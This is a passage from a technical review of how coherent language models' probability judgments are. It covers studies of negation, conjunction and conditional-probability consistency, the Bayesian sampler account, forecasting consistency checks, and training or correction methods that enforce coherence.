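Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, avoided the ambiguities of English by training models on an artificial language. Every sentence in it has the form aRb or aSb, where a and b are two of 200 names and the relations R and S work like "less than" and "greater than". The researchers trained 60 networks with the T5 design, which can fill in missing words, on texts by simulated authors. Each author had consistent beliefs about the order of the names, but authors could disagree with one another. The researchers measured a model's credence in aRb by hiding the middle symbol and taking the model's probability for R.

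The models satisfied complementarity from the start, but the readout nearly guaranteed this. For two different names, the negation of aRb is aSb, and R and S are alternatives for the same hidden position in the same prompt. Once a model has learned that only these two symbols can appear there, their probabilities must sum to about 1. The result is no more informative than the "yes" and "no" shares for one question summing to 1.

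The models did worse on the rules that link different prompts, which were a real test. Reversing the order of two known facts in the prompt changed the models' credences, although it should not have. They also violated the rule that P(A | B) × P(B) must equal P(B | A) × P(A), which follows from the definition of conditional probability. Depending on the model, more than 15% of the transitivity checks failed. These checks required the conclusion to be at least as probable as the product of the two premises' probabilities, which is stricter than probability theory. Credences of 0.6 in each premise and 0.3 in the conclusion fail because 0.3 is less than 0.36, but they are coherent because the true minimum is 0.2.

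Betz and Richardson then trained the models on their own output. At each of 300 steps, a model generated texts starting from sentences to which it assigned high credence, then trained on the sentences from its most probable texts and some of the original material. The researchers didn't specify which sentences contradicted each other, yet violations of the transitivity and conditional-probability rules became smaller. When they later introduced a fact that contradicted the original texts, models that continued self-training adopted it without losing coherence. Without self-training, the measures of transitivity violation more than quadrupled. Betz and Richardson take this as evidence that a word-predicting model can acquire coherent credences, though they note that they tested only small models and a language with one kind of sentence.

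## Probabilities that models state in words

A stated probability is a single number, so researchers can test many linked questions without collecting 16 replies to each and grouping them by meaning. Models from 2023 and 2024 often broke even the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. The best models of 2026 satisfy that rule almost exactly and fail mostly when several probabilities have to be consistent with one another.

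### A human pattern in early models

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events set in 2025. Half the pairs described the weather on a random day in England, such as "rainy" and "cold". The rest concerned politics and society, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union. For each pair, A and B, the models gave separate probabilities for A, B, both, at least one, and each without the other. They had to reply with only a number.

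The researchers combined these probabilities into sums that must equal zero, including

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

When people answer such questions, sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms average about zero. Sums with one extra added term are positive, and sums with two extra are about twice as large. All four models showed the same pattern. The larger models deviated less, and Zhu and Griffiths found slightly more incoherence at temperature 1 than at 0. When they repeated each question five times, the answers varied most for events with intermediate probabilities, as people's answers do.

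A bias towards 0.5 would produce this pattern of sums. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would get 0 for the first sum and 0.5 for the second.

### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, had already proposed a reason why sensible people might pull their answers towards 0.5. Suppose someone at a village fair wonders how likely a throw is to knock a coconut off its stick. They remember or imagine a few throws and count the successes. If they recall a single throw, which hit the coconut and knocked it off, the share of successes is 1, but it would be rash to conclude that every throw will succeed. A more careful person allows for the small sample by adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures. If S of N throws succeeded, the estimate is

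(S + β) / (N + 2β)

With β = 1, the single remembered throw gives a probability of 2/3 for hitting the coconut, 2/3 for hitting it and knocking it off, and 1/3 for hitting it without knocking it off. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. The adjustment makes estimates from small samples more accurate if β is reasonable, but it also makes them incoherent.

Over many samples, the estimate for an event of probability p averages

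(1 − 2d) × p + d, where d = β / (N + 2β)

Each term in a sum therefore contains an extra d. These extras cancel if the sum adds as many terms as it subtracts. If it adds one more term than it subtracts, the error is d, and if it adds two more, the error is 2d. For example, d is 0.1 when N = 8 and β = 1. Probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A" and 0.7 for "A or B" then become 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66 on average, so the second sum above equals 0.10 instead of 0.

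A negation test cannot detect this, because the average estimates for a statement and its negation, (1 − 2d) × p + d and (1 − 2d) × (1 − p) + d, always add up to 1. With three exhaustive answers, the total is 1 + d. Li and colleagues found a similar contrast in Jev, whose average gap was 0.064 for negation pairs but 0.141 for three exhaustive labels. With d = 0.14, the formula predicts averages of 0.38 for a single label and 0.62 for "either of these two labels", very close to Jev's averages. But it also confines average estimates to between 0.14 and 0.86, and Jev sometimes went outside that range, so the formula fits its averages better than its individual answers.

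The same account can explain why people sometimes judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts, if they draw fewer samples for more complicated events. Suppose A has a probability of 0.10 and "A and B" has a probability of 0.08. With β = 1, eight samples for A and three for "A and B", the estimates average 0.18 for A and 0.25 for "A and B".

*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) gives a rival explanation, in which people count remembered cases without adjustment but misread each one with probability d. This gives the same average, (1 − 2d) × p + d, and random variation alone can make someone occasionally rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. Zhu and colleagues show that the two accounts make different predictions for conditional probabilities, which the study of language models did not include.

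Zhu and Griffiths accept that their results fit both accounts, but they prefer the Bayesian sampler for a theoretical reason. Predicting the next word can be written as an average over unknown quantities, weighted by how plausible each one is given the prompt:

p(next word | prompt) = ∫ p(next word | θ) × p(θ | prompt) dθ

Here θ is the event's underlying probability. The derivation treats words as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Zhu and Griffiths admit that this may not hold for tokens. The derivation also assumes that the model reports θ truthfully. Even if both assumptions hold, the equation does not explain why answers should move towards 0.5, and it's unclear what N would be in a model that writes one number without reviewing any cases. The link to the Bayesian sampler is therefore a conjecture.

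In both accounts the underlying beliefs are coherent and only the reports are incoherent, so incoherent stated probabilities don't by themselves show incoherent beliefs. This defence doesn't apply to answer-class probabilities, which are plain shares of the sampled replies, with no imaginary replies added. If a model's beliefs are coherent and sampling faithfulness holds, every sum of this type should average zero over repeated samples, however few replies each sample contains.

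*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* offers the sampler as a possible explanation for why people whose probability judgments are more coherent also tend to be more accurate. In this model, someone who draws more samples needs less adjustment, so their judgments tend to be both more coherent and closer to the truth.

### Negations and broader or narrower claims

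Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, collected 517 claims whose truth is uncertain, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. GPT-4o wrote the claims, along with a negation, a narrower version and a broader version of each, and the researchers checked them by hand. They used some of the claims to choose a prompt and 400 to test the models. To save money, they tested GPT-4o on only 100 of the 400. The models stated a probability five times for each claim, and the researchers averaged the answers.

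| Model | Negation pairs more than 10 points from 100% | Narrower claim rated lower | Broader claim rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.2% | 59.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 66.2% | 45.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 62.7% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| Average of all seven models | 72.1% | 58.4% | 71.8% |

The last two columns overstate the number of violations. Freedman and Toni count equal probabilities as failures because there is always some chance that the broader claim is true and the narrower one false. But a model that rounds to the nearest 5% will give 60% for two claims whose unrounded probabilities are 61% and 62%. The paper doesn't report how many failures were ties, so the 41.6% average failure rate for narrower claims is an upper limit on how often the models gave the narrower claim a higher probability.

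Rounding is a much weaker explanation for the errors on negations. If a model rounds both probabilities to the nearest 5%, their total moves by at most 5 points, and the table counts only gaps above 10. Random sampling of the stated number was not the main cause either. For the two OpenAI models, the researchers also averaged the five most likely number tokens, weighted by their probabilities. In one example, "95" had a probability of 0.803 and "90" had 0.179, and the weighted average was 94. With this method, 54.9% of GPT-4o mini's negation pairs and 58.0% of GPT-4o's were still more than 10 points off. Asking the models to think step by step left the average across models almost unchanged, at 72.7%.

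### Ten rules for forecasts

Coherence is a natural test for forecasts, because nobody can yet check the answers. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used two sets of questions, one from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and the other from news articles. All the questions had been settled only after the models' training ended. They combined the questions into groups linked by ten rules, asked the model each question separately, and compared the number of violations with the accuracy of its forecasts.

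Their measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee by trading against the model in a prediction market whose prices follow a logarithmic formula. If a model gives a statement probability p and its negation q, the profit is

−2 × log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For all ten rules, the researchers count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.01, so they qualify.

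The table shows how often OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini broke each rule. It also gives the correlation, across the models and prompts tested, between violations of the rule and forecast error (Brier score). A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were less accurate. Each cell gives the figure for site questions first and news questions second. The last column shows whether a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass.

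| Rule | o1-mini violations | Correlation with error | Always 50% passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 | Yes |
| Rewording leaves P(A) unchanged | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 | Yes |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A entails B | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 | Yes |
| "A and B" within its limits | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 | Yes |
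| "A or B" within its limits | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 | Yes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 | No |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 | No |
| The same rule for three events | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 | No |
| P(A) is the average over B and not B | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 | Yes |

o1-mini violated the negation rule about as often as it gave different answers to a reworded question. Much of its trouble with negation could therefore come from instability under any change of wording, rather than a particular difficulty with "not". The rules for entailment and "and" are inequalities, which allow a range of answers, whereas the negation rule is an equation, which allows only one. The lower violation rates for entailment and "and" therefore don't show that o1-mini handles those rules better.

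Overall, more consistent forecasters were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62 on the site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. This is partly because better models tend to do better at everything. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated forecast error with the error rate on a general knowledge test and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, well below the 0.92 and 0.71 for consistency with the conditional probability rule. But they tested only a handful of models, with and without written reasoning, and left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%.

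On the news questions, the three strongest correlations belong to the three rules that the constant 50% forecaster fails. This may be because a cautious but ignorant forecaster can satisfy the other seven, so passing them is weaker evidence of knowledge. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the three rules had a correlation of only 0.20 on the site questions.

### GPT-5 on negations and conjunctions

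The negation problem seemed to disappear with GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reused a survey of Americans taken shortly before the 2020 presidential election. In each of 553 sessions, GPT-5 played a person with one respondent's age, gender, education and home state, and gave 78 probabilities, as whole numbers from 0 to 100, for events such as Joe Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri.

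| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap from 1: Trump wins a state, Biden wins it | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average gap from 1: all four outcomes for two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "And" rated above at least one of its parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "Or" rated below at least one of its parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |

Each session contained three negation pairs, for a total of 1,659. The answers were whole numbers, so an average gap of 0.00004 means that at most about seven pairs failed to add up to exactly 100.

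However, GPT-5 could see only its seven most recent answers, a limit that Imannezhad and colleagues chose to imitate human working memory. The session began with the six questions about single states, so when GPT-5 gave the second probability in a negation pair, it could always see the first and subtract it from 100. The 72 questions about combinations came afterwards, and for nearly all of them the single-state answers were no longer visible. The conjunction and disjunction tests compare the answers about combinations with the single-state answers, and GPT-5 failed almost a fifth of these tests. The researchers expected the number of visible answers to have only a minor effect but did not vary it. The near-perfect score on negations is therefore weak evidence about how GPT-5 would answer the two questions in separate conversations.

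The conjunction errors were probably not random noise. GPT-5 almost never rated "A and B" as more likely than both A alone and B alone. Noisy answers would sometimes do this, and people did it in more than a third of their errors. The sessions with the most conjunction errors also had the most disjunction errors, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people. The paper likens this pattern to quantum models of judgment, which use the mathematics of quantum theory to describe how considering one question changes the answer to the next. But it also says the correlation may be a by-product of low error rates.

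A simpler explanation follows from the rules of probability. If GPT-5's four answers satisfy P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), then whenever it rates "A and B" above A, it must rate "A or B" below B by the same amount, so one mistake counts as both errors. This would also explain why the two error rates are almost identical, although the paper does not report whether the answers satisfied the equation.

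The low error rates did not depend on knowing the result of the 2020 election. In a smaller run about the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates, the rates fell to 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions. Even a one-point excess counts as an error, so some of these errors may be trivial.

### Fourteen events for one stock

Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session, so the models could not see their other answers. They gave 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which yields 14 events after excluding the impossible and certain ones. One event is a return in the lowest range, and another is a return in either of the two middle ranges. The models answered questions about all 14 events for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The score was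 the guaranteed profit per unit staked.

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average profit, 0.002. Mistral Small 3.2, also an open model, had the highest, 0.199. This means that, on average, at least one of its 14 probabilities had to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are both newer than GPT-OSS-120B but were less coherent on this task.

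Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. This is not very surprising, because nobody can predict a stock's daily return well, so even an ideal forecaster would have a large Brier score, and an error of 0.2 in a probability adds only 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected score. The more coherent models were still generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence also separated the models more clearly than accuracy did. The difference in profit was distinguishable from zero for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 pairs for the difference in Brier score.

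Adding questions that link two stocks raised GPT-OSS-120B's profit by 0.0024, more than its whole score on one stock. Because extra events alone can raise the profit, Andrews and Sarkar also compared strongly and weakly linked sets of eight events. For example, a strongly linked set includes the probability that stock A lands in a given range and the four probabilities that A lands there while B lands in each of its ranges. These four must add up to the first. Strong links raised the profit by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 for two days. But the probabilities in a strongly linked set must satisfy one more equation than those in a weakly linked set, so the same errors in individual probabilities would show up more often. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasons worse about linked events.

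Adding a short note to the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also affected coherence. Most of the seven notes the researchers tried made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, some by a factor of ten. The largest drops in coherence came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one in which a self-described non-expert had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

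A pull towards 70% is more damaging than the Bayesian sampler's pull towards 50%, because it stops the probabilities of an event and its complement from adding up to 100%. If a model moves every answer a fifth of the way to 70%, probabilities of 60% and 40% become 62% and 46%, which add up to 108%. A pull of the same strength towards 50% leaves the total at 100%.

Adding relevant information did not always reduce incoherence. A count of how many past returns fell in each range reduced it, but telling the model how to use such counts increased it, as did adding the company's name or a news headline. Random variation explains little of this, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. When GPT-OSS-120B got all 14 questions in a single prompt instead of in separate conversations, its incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would cause.

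### Inference through a hidden cause

Potash tested the sum over intermediate answers that links a multi-step question to its parts. In one of his examples, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close. Each paper is either careful or careless, and its record of past reports is a clue to which. A model has to give the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a certain paper is careful, and the probability of closure in each case. In the correct solution, the paper is careful with probability 0.258, and closure has a probability of 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The probability of closure must therefore be

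0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A model with wrong beliefs can still pass, because the sum uses the model's own probabilities for every possible hidden state. This avoids the flaw in Matta and colleagues' MuSiQue test, which counted factual errors as incoherence. Potash asked each question in a separate session and chose problems whose correct probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so that models could not pass by being certain of everything.

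He measured the gap in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which gives differences in probability more weight near 0 and 1. If a model's direct answer were 0.40 but its other answers implied 0.307, the gap would be 0.41. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The persistent gap, calculated from problems asked in three wordings, excludes the variation due to rewording.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
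|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The first two models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. The persistent gap was distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Because this gap is an average of squares, a few very large gaps can raise it above the ordinary average. This happened with DeepSeek, which was almost exact on most problems but far off on a few. The estimates are rough because they come from only 57 problems asked in three wordings. Claude Opus 5.5's estimate of 0.00 has an interval from 0 to 0.14, so it does not show that the model is more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol.

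The gap depended heavily on the problem. When a newspaper or fault-diagnosis problem stated every probability as a number, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The gaps were larger when the text used expressions such as "usually" or "most sources are careful". A model might interpret "usually" as 70% in one session and 80% in another, which could produce a gap even if its reasoning was correct. But the kind of problem mattered more than the vague wording. Gemini's average gap was only 0.08 on verbal problems about which of three faults a machine had, but 0.64 on verbal problems where a claim was true only if several connected claims were all true, such as the claim that a publisher has its offices in a certain building and also publishes a certain author. Haiku's gap rose from 0.11 to 0.80 between the same two kinds of problem.

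The models handled simpler checks well. Their probabilities for the possible hidden states added up to 1, with a median error of at most 0.02 for every model. In another check, they saw a table of batteries from two production lines and were asked how a battery would do if it were made to charge slowly. Technicians had used slow charging mainly on one line, so the correct method is to average the results for the two lines. All the models' direct answers matched this average on every problem but one, where DeepSeek and GLM each gave the raw success rate for batteries that had actually received the treatment.

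Direct answers tended to be less accurate when the gap was larger. Within each model, the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the error of the direct answer was 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one of them must be wrong. The sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, so it was not a reliable correction.

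Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least, although they differ from the others in many ways besides length. Comparing different wordings of the same problem is more informative, and this comparison also showed no detectable relation between how much a model wrote and the size of its gap.

### From negations to richer links

In 2024, more than half of o1-mini's negation pairs exceeded the threshold of 0.5 and 0.6. In 2026, all seven of Potash's models typically came within 0.02 of the required total for hidden states. When there are only two hidden states, such as careful and careless, this is a negation test, and it is better evidence than GPT-5's near-perfect score because each question was asked in a separate session. But the 0.02 figure is based on medians, which can be small even if a few errors are large, and nobody has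 given the older and newer models the same questions.

The remaining failures involve conjunctions and sums over unstated causes. There are at least two reasons to expect this. First, a negation test can miss some distortions. If both probabilities are pulled equally towards 0.5, they still add up to 1, but the distortion shows up when three or more probabilities have to be consistent. Second, to satisfy the more complex rules, a model must in effect make the same inference about the newspaper's reliability in every session, even when the question mentions only the plant.

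### Scores on different scales

These results cannot be ranked because the same probabilities can look better or worse depending on the measure. The table applies four measures to three hypothetical negation pairs. The log-odds gap compares the probability of a statement with 1 minus the probability of its negation.

| Statement, negation | Distance of total from 1 | Guaranteed profit per unit staked | Profit in a logarithmic market | Log-odds gap |
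|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.41 |
| 0.95, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 1.21 |
| 0.98, 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.71 |

The third pair looks much more coherent than the first on three of the measures but less coherent on the fourth. So we can't tell how the models would compare on a common test from a gap of 0.08 in Potash's study and a profit of 0.199 in Andrews and Sarkar's.

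Sampling noise complicates comparisons between stated probabilities and sampled answers. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always stated the same number when asked again, whereas estimating each of two probabilities from 16 replies can put a coherent model's negation total off by 0.14 on average. The effect would be even larger on Potash's log-odds scale. He treats probabilities above 0.99 as 0.99, so an answer class with 16 of 16 replies would have log-odds of 4.6, and one with 15 of 16 would have 2.7. A single different reply would therefore change the log-odds by 1.9, about five times the average gap of his least coherent model.

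The questions also differ. Most tests of stated probabilities ask about events that are uncertain for everyone, such as tomorrow's stock return. A model that answers like the quiz contestant would never say "yes" to an event it considers 40% likely, so its sampled share of "yes" answers would be 0 while its stated probability would be 0.40. Matta and colleagues collected both readouts on the same factual questions, but saturation and the flaw in their MuSiQue test make that comparison unreliable too.

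## What happens when coherence is enforced

If a model's probabilities for linked questions conflict, a researcher can make them consistent and check whether the answers improve. An improvement suggests that the model had usable information that the conflict obscured. But improvements can also come from averaging out noise, correct answers supplied in training, or the geometry of squared error. None of the studies below enforced coherence on answer-class probabilities across linked questions. Most worked with token probabilities or stated probabilities.

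### Moving probabilities to the nearest coherent set

If a model gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. In general, if the sum of the two probabilities differs from 1 by s, the correction moves each probability by s/2. This reduces the sum of the two squared errors by s²/2, whichever statement is true.

Even if a program answers both questions with random numbers between 0 and 1, the correction lowers its average squared error from 0.333 to 0.292. A lower squared error over a set of linked questions is therefore weak evidence that the model contained information that its original answers didn't reflect. Stronger evidence would be more correct answers, or a larger drop in error on the original question than asking that question again would produce.

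*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* measured how the correction affected accuracy on 206 groups of linked statements about real facts, using first-token probabilities from Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model. Accuracy rose from 0.527 to 0.612 on negation pairs but fell from 0.500 to 0.468 on paraphrase pairs.

A general bias towards "yes" could explain the difference. Suppose the model's credence in a statement is c, but the model adds b to every probability of "yes". It then gives the statement c + b and the negation 1 − c + b, and the correction returns c because the bias cancels. Two paraphrases both get c + b, so averaging them leaves the bias in place. Where paraphrases disagree, averaging can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a model gives two wordings of a true statement 0.55 and 0.40, both become 0.475, and the number of right answers drops from one to zero even though the total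 squared error falls slightly. The paraphrase result may also be chance, since a drop of 3 points on at most a few hundred statements is only a handful of answers.

The method of correction also affects accuracy. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, asked Gemma 2 9B for the probabilities of dice rolls, such as a 5 on a six-sided die, and of their complements. On 480 test events, the sum of the two stated probabilities differed from 1 by 0.137 on average. Dividing each pair by its total nearly eliminated this gap but raised the mean squared error from 0.093 to 0.101. By the s²/2 rule, moving each pair to the nearest coherent pair would have lowered the error to 0.088 or less. Dividing by the total can distort a pair badly when both numbers are low. For example, it turns 0.20 and 0.05 into 0.80 and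 0.20, while the nearest coherent pair is 0.575 and 0.425.

Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the model's internal activations hold more coherent probabilities than its replies. They trained a network to compress the activations for each question into a few numbers and rebuild them. Flipping the sign of the first number, z, had to produce the activations for the complementary question. They then read z as log-odds, giving a probability of eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ). The training never used the true probabilities. On the test events, the recovered probabilities had an average gap of 0.038, but their squared error was 0.101, no better than that of the stated numbers. Both had a correlation of 0.73 with the true probabilities. The recovered probabilities were therefore more coherent but not more accurate, and their coherence came largely from the sign-flip constraint that the researchers had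 imposed.

### Forecasts with and without a consistency penalty

The most informative comparison comes from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.1 searched the web and gave probabilities for 1,587 questions about future events from ForecastBench. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote linked ones: its negation, sets of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and chains of broader and narrower events. GPT-5.1 forecast these separately.

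The researchers then trained a smaller Qwen model to revise the forecasts. The model received all the linked questions together, along with GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning. Training rewarded it about equally for accuracy on the original questions, consistency across the linked questions and closeness to the first forecasts. The table shows the change from GPT-5.1's first forecasts. Violations here are the squared difference between the probabilities' total and 1, and the Brier score covers only the original questions.

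| Method | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained on ten runs of one question, without linked questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Trained without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

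Removing either the consistency penalty or the linked questions left accuracy unchanged, within the margin of error, while removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. The trained model therefore seems to have become more accurate by weighing GPT-5.1's evidence better, and much of the coherence followed without a specific penalty. Perfect coherence can even accompany worse forecasts, as it did when GPT-5.1 attempted the reconciliation itself.

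Yuan and colleagues give an example of how a correction can do harm. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the correction reduces the total squared distance from the truth from 0.040 to 0.025. But it moves the first forecast, which was exactly right, 5 percentage points away from the truth, so someone who only wanted that forecast is worse off.

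Their averages also make it possible to work out how much the negated questions contributed. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the negated ones, and the mean squared gap between their total and 1 was 0.047. Correcting each pair would give both questions a score of

(0.152 + 0.176)/2 − 0.047/4 = 0.152

The score on the original questions would not improve. But with the best possible weights, about three quarters on the original forecast and one quarter on the negated one, it would improve by 1.7%. The ten-run result implies that averaging in one more run of the original question would improve it by about 3.6%, so for this forecaster, asking the negated question would help less than asking the original question again.

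One reason is that most of the incoherence on negation pairs was noise. Averaging ten runs cut the mean squared gap by 76% on negation pairs but by only 21% on larger sets of alternatives. If the runs are independent, random variation accounts for about 85% of the squared gap on negation pairs and 24% on the larger sets. The larger sets are therefore a better place to look for incoherence that averaging can't remove.

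### Training with a penalty for incoherence

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book as a training penalty. Like any check of coherence, this penalty can be computed without knowing the correct answers, and by de Finetti's theorem it is zero only if the probabilities are coherent. The paper contains no training experiments, and Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model can still have terrible beliefs.

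*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* gives a reason ordinary training may leave incoherence in place. Suppose half the writers in a collection of texts assert a statement, the other half deny it, and each camp has its own style. If a prompt's style makes it 70% likely that the writer is from the first camp, the best predictor gives the statement 0.7. For a prompt in the other style, it gives 0.3. Both numbers are correct predictions of the text, but they can't both be one speaker's credence. More data would not remove the difference. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, since different roles need not agree.

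The same paper on arbitrage reports training Qwen2.5 1.5B to answer factual questions with such a penalty. The penalty applied to any profit a bettor could guarantee from the model's probabilities for a statement and its negation, or for one statement asked in two formats (Russian yes/no and English true/false). In a first experiment with four runs, the median profit on unseen negation pairs fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the runs fell to chance on questions that required chaining several comparisons. The paper reports two forms of collapse, in which a model could give every statement a probability of 0.5 or give extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

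The remedy was to add a calibration term, which penalizes the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth for statements whose answers are known. With it, eight of ten runs were stable. The median profit on negation pairs was 0.282 after ordinary training on the task, 0.118 with the calibration term alone, and 0.0015 with both the calibration term and the arbitrage penalty. The calibration term alone therefore achieved 58% of the total reduction. This is expected, because a model that learns the truth of both a statement and its negation will also learn to give them probabilities that add up to 1. Across formats, the calibration term alone did not help. The mean profit was 0.116 with ordinary training, 0.137 with the calibration term, and 0.041 with both.

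Accuracy barely changed. The model answered 84.8% of unseen factual questions correctly with both additions and 83.2% with ordinary training, a difference smaller than the variation of about 3 points between individual runs. The penalty thus made the probabilities agree without drawing out much extra knowledge. Its effect did extend to wording the model had not been trained on. In a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, the profit on a negation phrase absent from training was 0.005 with the penalty, compared with 0.126 after ordinary training.

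Larger models can score well on this measure merely because their probabilities are saturated. Before any extra training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a median profit of almost zero across all the links tested. But for every kind of link, at least 90% of its probabilities were above about 0.95 or below 0.05, even though many of the statements were about invented people and things. The paper concludes that part of the apparent improvement with size is "confident degeneration". SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from another family, behaved more sensibly and was much less confident about invented things than about real ones.

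Some penalties encourage this overconfidence. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) trained Llama 2 7B to maximize the probability that a logical rule holds. They computed this probability from the model's "yes" and "no" token probabilities, treating the statements as independent. For negation pairs, this is the same score that Richardson and colleagues used. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 score only 0.52, while 0.99 and 0.01 score 0.98, although both pairs are coherent. The arbitrage penalty is zero for both, but maximizing this score pushes an uncertain model towards certainty. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what the model learns.

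The next table shows their results on simple facts such as "an albatross is a bird". F1 is an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that suits collections where most statements are false.

| Training rule | F1 on facts | Negation pairs with opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.27 | 34% |
| Negation | 0.22 | 48% |
| Implication, with known facts | 0.98 | 1% |
| Both, with known facts | 0.75 | 82% |

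A model that ignored the word "not" would produce the third row, since it could classify plain facts almost perfectly while giving every negation the same answer as the original. Enforcing one rule can therefore make a model much less consistent with another. The second row comes closest to testing coherence alone, because the negation rule uses no correct answers. Consistency improved in that row, but the F1 score fell slightly, although the paper's text describes it as rising. Accuracy rose substantially only when training also supplied facts.

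Training for accuracy can improve coherence. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced violations of the consistency rules devised by Paleka and colleagues, although the training did not target those rules.

### Answering the same question repeatedly

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closest to working with answer-class probabilities. They had a model write up to 100 answers to one multiple-choice question in a single reply, so each answer followed the earlier ones. A coherent believer learns nothing from its own guesses, so its probabilities for the next answer should equal the average of its probabilities for any later answer. This condition is called the martingale property.

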